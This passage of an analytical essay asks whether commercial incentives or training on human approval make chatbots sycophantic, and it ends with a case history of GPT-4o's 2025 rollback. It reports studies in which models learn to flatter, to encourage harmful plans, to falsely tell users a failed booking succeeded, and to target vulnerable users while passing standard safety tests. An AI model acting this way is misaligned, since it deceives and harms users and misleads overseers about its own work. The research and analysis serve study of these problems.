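Companion apps appeal more directly to users' feelings. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), design features that create an illusion of social presence make a companion feel authentic. Users then attribute social qualities to it, which encourages them to use it more and can lead to emotional attachment. In a commentary for UnHerd, Carl Miller predicts that compelling characters will beat more powerful tools in the next race for attention. He says ChatGPT has more users but keeps them for only around 14 minutes per session, while Character.AI users average two hours a day. The comparison is rough because a person can have several sessions a day.

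It isn't always clear what counts as more capable, though. Project Liberty, which campaigns for technology that serves people instead of platforms, quotes Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. Barcay expects people to use the AI product that "just gets you". But a chatbot that understands people better is arguably more capable. The premise is easier to defend for changes such as extra praise or a more prominent button, which don't affect the model's abilities.

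The premise about rivals has the least evidence. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes a fictional company, Dotori, that sells an AI companion to a man who treats it as a spouse. Rivals could undercut Dotori's price by selling behavioral data to insurers or political campaigns, or offer free companions supported by advertising. The example shows how competitive pressure might work, but the market is invented. In the real market, a developer told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that stronger age checks would only drive users away. He may be right, but a developer who simply didn't want to introduce the checks would have said the same.

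Competition could also discourage tuning. Many of the ChatGPT users whose discussions Noshin and colleagues studied found the praise a waste of time, and a rival with a blunter chatbot might attract such users. Users attached to one companion may be slow to switch, which gives its maker some room to stop tuning. But a company with no rivals would still owe its investors a return, so a weaker form of the argument can hold without the premise of competition.

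Together, the premises suggest that companies that depend on consumers and need to grow will be tempted to tune their products for engagement wherever they expect it to be profitable, and that many will do so. How many do, and how far they go, depends on costs that are not specified in the argument.

### From attention to intimacy

Critics of social media made a related argument before chatbots became popular. They used the term "attention economy" for the business of capturing people's time and selling it to advertisers. Zuboff's version centers on behavioral surplus, which she defines as data about users beyond what a company needs to improve its product. Companies use this surplus to predict what people will do and sell the predictions, mainly to advertisers. She calls this a new logic of accumulation.

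In Zuboff's account, competition pushes companies first to collect more data, because predictions improve with volume, and then to seek more varied and intimate data, such as tone of voice and mood. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. They learn how to shape it through experiments, which began with A/B tests of web pages.

Zuboff's theory applies most naturally to chatbots that carry advertising or whose makers sell what they learn about users. Critics understandably apply it to chatbots in general, since people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine, but it fits some of them badly. Zuboff holds that users are neither the buyers nor the product, only the source of raw material, whereas someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot is a buyer. And if a company uses conversations only to train a better chatbot, it is improving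 its product, so by Zuboff's definition it has collected no surplus.

The Center for Humane Technology, in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), argues that AI companies have moved from commodifying attention to commodifying people's capacity to bond. On its podcast, the Center says the incentive to maximize engagement is unchanged, but companies now race for affection and even intimacy instead of attention. An essay in Persuasion adds trust and loyalty to the list.

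This matters commercially because a bond is harder to break than a habit of scrolling. Zak Stein, a researcher whose views the Center has publicized, says capturing attention is like substance abuse, while capturing attachment is like a bad relationship. His psychological claims include an untested hypothesis about mirror neurons and go well beyond the economics. But if he is even partly right about attachment, the first company to form the bond gains a lot, because later rivals will struggle to win the user away.

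The Center for Humane Technology's explanation of why companies do this draws on both accounts that this reference compares. In one article, the Center claims that companies design companions to keep people chatting so that they can extract data to feed their underlying models. If that were the whole motive, engagement would be an input to the capability race, and the makers of companion apps would have little reason to want engagement once they had enough data. The Center also blames game theory, the logic of strategic competition, which it calls a framework that people chose and could choose to give up. Marx would have been less hopeful, because a company whose managers adopt a more cooperative outlook still has the same investors.

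Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, apply the idea of commodification to companion apps in more detail. They describe a business model of "friendship-as-a-service", in which an app sells constant companionship to lonely people. Competitive pressure drives developers to maximize engagement and make money from it, so they can profit by prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. They add that as governments spend less on mental health services and community life, people who need company turn to whatever they can buy.

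Muldoon and Parke accept that a company can serve both its own interests and its users' by offering something people value. They think these interests diverge when the company deepens users' attachment and raises retention at the expense of their wellbeing. They exclude general-purpose models from their analysis because the financial incentives behind those models are markedly different. Their argument therefore can't simply be applied to ChatGPT, although its makers also need subscribers to renew.

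*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) builds on Muldoon and Parke's work. It argues that researchers should ask why users become attached, but also how platform design and political economy produce the conditions for attachment and then unsettle them. The paper treats users' bad experiences as a result of the same conditions that make AI companionship possible, rather than as isolated failures. If that is correct, a company that fixes one harmful feature is likely to produce another.

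### Does the argument need Marx?

An economist could accept all four premises and still find Marx's theory unnecessary. A company that maximizes profit will tune its chatbot for engagement whenever the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost, as the firms in the previous section's two-firm example did. Evidence of such tuning therefore can't by itself favour the accumulation account over ordinary profit-seeking.

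Accumulation adds pressure to grow. Suppose investors buy into a chatbot company at a valuation of $10 billion when its profit is $200 million a year. If the profit never rises, their return is 2% a year, so the company is profitable but a poor investment. It could leave its chatbot alone if it only had to stay profitable, but to justify its valuation it needs more revenue every year. Once most of the people who are likely to subscribe have done so, much of the increase has to come from keeping them longer or charging them more. Tuning for engagement should therefore intensify as new subscribers become scarce, even at a company that is already doing well.

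This prediction is useful, but it isn't unique to Marx. Shareholders who pay a high price expect growth, as any finance textbook explains. Marx goes further and claims that no amount of growth would be enough, but it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish his claim from the textbook one.

Accumulation also implies that a company is indifferent to what it sells. Marx insists that the usefulness of the product is never the capitalist's real aim. Imagine a company with $10 million to spend that expects to get back $12 million from a more capable model or $15 million from a friendlier one. If it cares only about the return, it will choose the friendlier model. A company that wanted above all to build the most capable AI would choose the more capable model and forgo the extra $3 million. Indifference to the product therefore distinguishes accumulation from a pure capability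 race, but not from profit maximization, which leads to the same choice. In practice, even accumulation and a capability race are hard to tell apart, because a company might sell a friendlier model this year to pay for a more capable one next year.

Finally, Marx offers a reason why companies pursue more revenue, a preference that economists usually take as given. He argues that companies that don't will eventually lose their place to those that do. Some economists have similarly argued that competition weeds out companies that neglect profit. The argument about chatbots therefore changes very little if readers take "accumulation" to mean profit-seeking under pressure from investors to grow.

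### What would count against it

A more serious worry is that the account can seem to explain anything a company does, in which case it rules nothing out. Making a chatbot more flattering can be explained as seeking revenue, and removing the flattery as protecting the company's reputation and so its future revenue. Losses of billions can be described as investment in growth. Even a company that spends everything on capability can be made to fit, because capability is something to sell, and the race is then just the form that accumulation takes in this industry.

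The clearest evidence against the account would be a company making a lasting commercial sacrifice without outside pressure. Suppose a company's own A/B tests show that a less flattering version of its chatbot loses 5% of subscribers. The company releases that version anyway and keeps it for years, with no pressure from courts, regulators or the press, and investors continue to fund it. One such case would count strongly against the account, and several would refute it. Without the test result, nobody could be sure that the company had given anything up. The absence of legal pressure matters because writers in this tradition accept that outside force can restrain companies. Zuboff, for example, thinks that democracies could constrain surveillance capitalism or even outlaw it.

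Real cases are rarely so clear. Fancsiki, who runs a companion app called AICHIKI, told the Bureau's reporters that he had raised the app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16 before speaking to them. A declared minimum turns away few users without strong checks to enforce it, so he seems to have sacrificed little by raising it. He may also have been thinking of his own legal risk, since other companion companies have faced lawsuits. After speaking to the Bureau, he also required that characters created in the app be presented as 16 or older.

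Stein's proposals for humane AI would be a better test. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, he recommends limiting AI systems to narrow subjects and making them boring by design, so that they are never more engaging than real people. The article concedes that companions built this way would be less profitable and less "sticky". If companies widely and voluntarily adopted these principles and still kept their users and investors, that would be strong evidence against the account.

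Comparisons between companies could test individual premises. If a companion app with no outside investors and no need to make money tuned for engagement as aggressively as its investor-backed rivals, the need to return investors' money would not be driving the tuning. If models that earn nothing from consumers were as flattering as those that do, an accident of training would be a more likely cause of the flattery than revenue. If companies kept investing in capability even though their own figures showed that tuning was more profitable, the race would explain their behaviour better than capital accumulation would.

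Most of the evidence for such tests is in companies' internal experiments and budgets. Outsiders usually have to judge from what a company did after learning that its chatbot was flattering people, and from how much it lost by correcting the problem.

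## How training on user approval produces sycophancy

Training a chatbot on human approval can teach it to flatter people even if no one at the company wanted that. Developers commonly train chatbots this way, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. A charity that used the same method could also produce a chatbot that flatters people. We therefore need to know how much flattery the training method produces by itself before treating flattery as a sign of commercial pressure.

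### From a choice between two answers to a habit

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses to prompts. The reinforcement learning described earlier then uses these scores, because people could not rate every response a chatbot writes during training.

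To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians use to rank things by comparing them in pairs. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, a person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason somebody preferred A, so A's score rises in the same way whether people chose it because it agreed with them or because it was correct.

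Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm that antibiotics will cure his cold. An accurate response tells him that they won't, and a flattering one praises his instincts. As in the earlier example of the business plan, a response's score is a weighted sum, and the numbers are again invented:

$$r = w_1 \times \text{accuracy} + w_2 \times \text{approval}.$$

The accurate response has an accuracy of 1 and an approval of 0, and the flattering one has the reverse. With $w_1 = 1.2$ and $w_2 = 0.8$, the accurate response scores 0.4 higher, so the formula predicts that people will prefer it 60% of the time. If the weight on approval doubles to 1.6, the flattering response scores 0.4 higher and would be preferred 60% of the time.

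Reinforcement learning can turn this modest shift into a large one. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a chatbot that pursues the score without limit tends to produce strange text. The best balance between score and penalty gives each response $y$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability beforehand and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Say the chatbot flattered this user 10% of the time before training, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the lower weight on approval, it ends up flattering him 0.2% of the time. With the higher weight, it flatters him 86% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this balance exactly, and real responses differ in many more ways than two. But the example shows how a chatbot can flatter people far more consistently than raters prefer flattery.

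The weight on approval can rise in two ways. Raters may care more about being agreed with, and the reward model then learns this preference from their choices without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Or the company may add a separate score for user approval, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, looked for this preference in data the company had collected from crowd-workers, who had chosen the more helpful of two responses. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' scores is the sum of the features'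 effects.

Their formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though people also rewarded truthfulness. The most influential features changed a response's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 56% corresponds to a gap of 0.24. With the penalty from the antibiotics example, that gap would raise flattery from 10% to 55% if the two responses were otherwise equally good, but the flattering one is often worse because it is less truthful.

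Sharma and colleagues also found that optimizing a chatbot against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they generated up to 32 responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the responses deferred less to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated more of users' mistakes and tailored its feedback more to what they liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training on ordinary text and example answers probably contributes too.

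Raters can't penalize flattery they don't recognize. In another of the experiments, Claude 2's reward model scored detailed corrections of 266 misconceptions against persuasive responses that endorsed the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false response from 4,096 attempts. People recognize flattery better when they already know the answer. Noshin and colleagues describe a user who proposed business ideas he knew were bad and noticed that ChatGPT endorsed them all.

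Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so a preference for agreement may be harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable responses were in three collections of human choices and also checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then measured the difference between how often people chose the more agreeable response in a pair and how often they chose the less agreeable one.

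The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

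Meta has its own chatbot and may prefer findings that human feedback is not to blame, but the results were in the same overall direction when two other models did the grading. The results suggest that developers have some control over how much flattery they train into a model, because they choose whose preferences to collect and what to ask them.

### When the developer asks for kindness

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that grades responses against written criteria. To see whether well-meant criteria could encourage sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to do so, including supportiveness and empathy. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a model to write grading instructions for each value. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts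 wrong.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on a second set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to be supportive, empathetic and so on agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite values. The difference was small but positive for all 20 values. When the researchers chose values at random, it was positive for some and negative for others.

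The paper also cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company might train a model to be warm because warm chatbots sell, or because its staff think people deserve kind answers. The training could produce the same sycophancy either way.

### Feedback from the people using the product

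Unlike paid raters, users have a stake in the conversation, and their ratings cost a company nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on these ratings suits companies' commercial interests. Chai Research, which makes companion chatbots, has gone further and trained on engagement itself.

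Williams and colleagues took a small Llama model that already had safety training and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained it on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

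In a third setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This goes beyond flattery, but it also happens because the model is rewarded for how satisfied users feel when they rate it.

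The researchers then made only some users responsive to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were responsive, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved their scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led the model to manipulate people more subtly.

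The researchers simulated these users and designed some of them to reward bad advice. They also gave the vulnerable users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a real user may give fewer clues. The experiment therefore can't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that a company could train on user ratings, see satisfaction rise, run the usual tests and miss serious harm to a small group.

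### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the same kind of problem in simulated markets. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. They then trained each model to write more like the winning drafts. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

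In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. They pair a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The sales figures combine the gain from one training method with the harm from the other, and the election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

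The table below lists each gain beside the harm from the same model, using the version trained on comments. The second column gives the percentage of contests the trained model won against the untrained one, so 50% means no gain.

| Market and model | Contests won | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
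| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose with success, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in the election task did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

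The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. Some of the deception was mundane, such as a pitch that described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

El and Zou conclude that market competition erodes alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend and value), but their experiment is better evidence that optimizing for an audience's approval produces deception. The drafts that competed during training came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its model to please customers could get the same result. Competition is one reason a company might optimize so hard for approval.

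### Do users want to be flattered?

Flattery is profitable only if users prefer it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found signs that users do in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*. They tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

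Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants according to the preprint. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers conclude that this gives developers an incentive to train models towards sycophancy.

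Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached much more reassuring conclusions in a broader experiment. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

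The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected such a chatbot to push people's choices further in the direction they were already leaning.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average without a chatbot and about 0.81 apart after talking to it. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Where a question had a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

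Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the answers outweighed the slant. Even a chatbot that mostly supports your view can mention something you had overlooked. But more slant made the advice less helpful. When they told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leanings, the share of supportive arguments rose to 77%, and the moderating effect shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even this version did not make choices more extreme than having no chatbot.

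### Will the market make it worse?

To test whether companies are making their models more flattering over time, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering one. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. If the slight rise since then continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering chatbot.

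Users found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that result was only marginally significant. The choice of model made a bigger difference, as users were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. This is some evidence that companies gain more from better models than from more flattering ones. But the two models differ in style as well as ability, and people judged them on short tasks that gave them little reason to want comfort.

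These findings may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, because the experiments made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery, and they point out that existing models may already be close to the level people like best. If so, users could prefer a somewhat flattering chatbot to a blunt one but still dislike one that flatters too much. The subject probably matters too, since someone who has fallen out with a friend has more reason to want support than someone estimating a tax bill.

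If companies have already found the level of flattery that users like best, there is little reason to fear that it will keep increasing. But companies tuning their models to please customers would also be expected to settle at that level. It may still be higher than the level that serves users best, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices were most moderate after they talked to the less flattering of the two chatbots. The results are therefore evidence against a market that rewards unlimited flattery, but they leave open whether companies keep flattery at its current level for the sake of revenue.

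The experiment is strong evidence about ordinary advice because the researchers took almost all of the tasks from an existing set instead of picking ones that suited their argument. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worry critics most, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake. The average result could also hide harm to a minority. If 2% of the participants were as vulnerable as the users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, that would be about 30 people. Participants also said only whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still be using it a month later.

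The comparison of 54 models also left out personalization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Still, adding memory to a chatbot may make it more sycophantic without any retraining, and a company that tests only the version without memory might not notice.

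### Where flattery comes from and who decides to keep it

Sycophancy can begin as a by-product of training on approval, as the technical explanation holds. Academic researchers with no product to sell produced flattery and deception in small open models by rewarding approval. Crowd-workers asked to choose helpful answers rewarded agreement. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user, although the companies behind them make their money in different ways. We can therefore infer very little about a company's motives from the fact that its chatbot flatters people.

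But training on user approval doesn't explain why sycophancy differs so much between finished products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without a user profile and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.2% to 47.9%. Companies that train on human approval face roughly the same temptation, but some evidently resist it better, so a high rate of sycophancy isn't an unavoidable result of modern training. Those companies may care more about the problem, have more capable models, or have more money to spend on testing.

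Reducing sycophancy can also take fairly little work. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's reward model by adding a short exchange to its input, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Responses chosen with this version were less sycophantic than those chosen with the original. Some sycophancy remained, because a reward model can favor true answers only when it can distinguish them from false ones.

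The company's motives matter more once training has made a model sycophantic, because the company must then decide whether to measure the sycophancy, how much to spend on reducing it, and whether to release the model anyway. Its choices can have innocent explanations. It might train on thumbs-up ratings because they are free and seem to show what helps people. It might fail to measure sycophancy because it is rushing to release a model before a rival does, as the race models would suggest. Or it might run the standard tests and miss the problem, as Williams and colleagues' results show it could.

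None of these explanations fits a company that found the flattery in its own tests and kept it because users return more often. A company that never ran the test is the hardest to judge, because its records would look the same whether it didn't think to check or preferred not to know.

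## GPT-4o, from user-preference training to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In between, the company learned that the model flattered people and had to decide several times how to respond. Outsiders know about this partly from OpenAI's own statements and partly from current and former employees, many of whom spoke to reporters anonymously. OpenAI would rather look careless than greedy, and employees who lost an internal argument may remember it as more clear-cut than it was. The facts are most reliable where the two kinds of source agree.

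### A training method that users liked

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' choices. ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question and recorded which one they preferred, millions of times a day. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal. According to people involved in the training, staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

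Users have an advantage over paid raters because they judge answers to their own questions and know what they wanted. But they choose before acting on the advice, and nobody has asked them to reward accuracy.

Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of reasoning and other abilities, but reportedly did much better on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. User signals also significantly raised engagement on the internal dashboards that track daily active users. Engineers therefore kept using them for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

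OpenAI has not published the size of any of these effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarizes a later Journal report, links GPT-4o to big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. Some of that growth would have happened regardless of the model's conversational style, because its other features also attracted users. In March 2025 it gained image generation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour.

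OpenAI's public record supports part of the employees' account. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o in August 2024 with a version that users "tend to prefer". OpenAI said this was "not a new frontier-class model" and that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the responses differed. The notes don't name the training method, so this may not have been a LUPO update, but they show that OpenAI released a version because people liked it, without claiming it was more capable. OpenAI later described all five of GPT-4o's major updates as focused on personality and helpfulness.

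Reasoning scores stayed flat while use rose, which favours a commercial explanation. A company that cared only about capability would have had little reason to keep using a method that barely improved it.

A defender of the race explanation could make three replies. First, tests of reasoning miss much of what makes an answer useful, such as whether it is clear or addresses what the person meant, so users may have been choosing better answers and not just more flattering ones. Second, a high rank on LM Arena could help a company in a capability race, since investors and researchers may take it as a sign of ability. Third, more users bring in more money for the next model. The first reply is a good reason not to equate popularity with flattery. The other two preserve the race explanation only by making popularity an input to the race, which the race models described earlier don't do.

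### The April 2025 update

By the spring of 2025 OpenAI had some warning that ChatGPT was affecting people strangely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails brought the behaviour to the company's attention.

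Engineers were meanwhile preparing a new version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, it combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

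The antibiotics example from the previous section shows how this might happen. There, a weight of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on approval led the chatbot to flatter the user 0.2% of the time. Suppose engineers are considering three changes, each of which adds 0.15 to the weight on approval. Any one alone raises flattery to 0.9%, which a tester could easily miss. All three together raise it to 15%, because the flattering answer now scores slightly higher than the accurate one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why testing changes one at a time may not reveal their combined effect.

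OpenAI narrowed the many candidates to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. The company and its employees give overlapping accounts of what happened next.

| | OpenAI's published account | What employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| **A/B test** | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. |
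| **Objections** | Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate users. It created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. |
| **Decision** | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, which was "the wrong call". | Performance metrics won out over the team's doubts. |

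According to both accounts, OpenAI released HH despite the doubts of people whose job was to judge its manner. The accounts differ on how clearly the company understood the problem. OpenAI describes a vague unease, while the employees say a team had identified the flattery and was discussing it by name. Perhaps the team raised it informally and nobody recorded it in the official test results. OpenAI does acknowledge that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

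The claim about users returning daily matters most for the commercial explanation, and it comes from four unnamed employees. OpenAI's published account includes no usage figures for HH.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs ratings, which its A/B tests also count. If that training had taught HH to win approval by flattering people, the test would have recorded the flattery as an improvement.

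A sycophancy test might have caught the problem, but OpenAI had none in its launch process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The published accounts describe a company that trusted the numbers it had, which could happen with or without a race. Skipping a test to ship sooner would fit the race models, but GPT-4o was almost a year old, and neither OpenAI nor the employees mention a rival's release that HH had to beat.

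### The rollback, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

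People in the A/B test had liked the version the public ridiculed, and both reactions may have been genuine, because an A/B test averages over everyone in it. Suppose 2% of people find a chatbot's praise unbearable and most others mildly enjoy it. In a test with 100,000 people, those 2,000 would barely affect the average. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the same 2% would be 10 million people, and some of them would post screenshots of the praise.

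OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, since people sometimes tire of praise, but someone who depends on a chatbot can be satisfied with it for a long time. In the second, OpenAI made more useful promises. It said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

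The speed of the rollback is evidence against the idea that OpenAI set out to hook people and didn't care about the effects. If the employees are right about daily returns, the company gave up a measured gain in retention within three days. It also chose to disclose publicly that it had overruled its own testers. But by Sunday the update had become an embarrassment, and a company that cared only about revenue might have withdrawn it too.

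The rollback did not remove the flattery, because the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had just written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported. GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

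The race explanation fits this episode better than any other, because removing the flattery would have made the model less capable. A commercial motive could also explain the decision, because people pay for help with mathematics and code. But that explanation doesn't depend on the flattery's effect on engagement, and nobody has reported that OpenAI chose GG because of that effect.

GG was then the default version of ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases show why it mattered that the company had fixed the most ridiculous flattery but left a milder form in place, though they don't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused or worsened, or how many would have happened with a blunter version.

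### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

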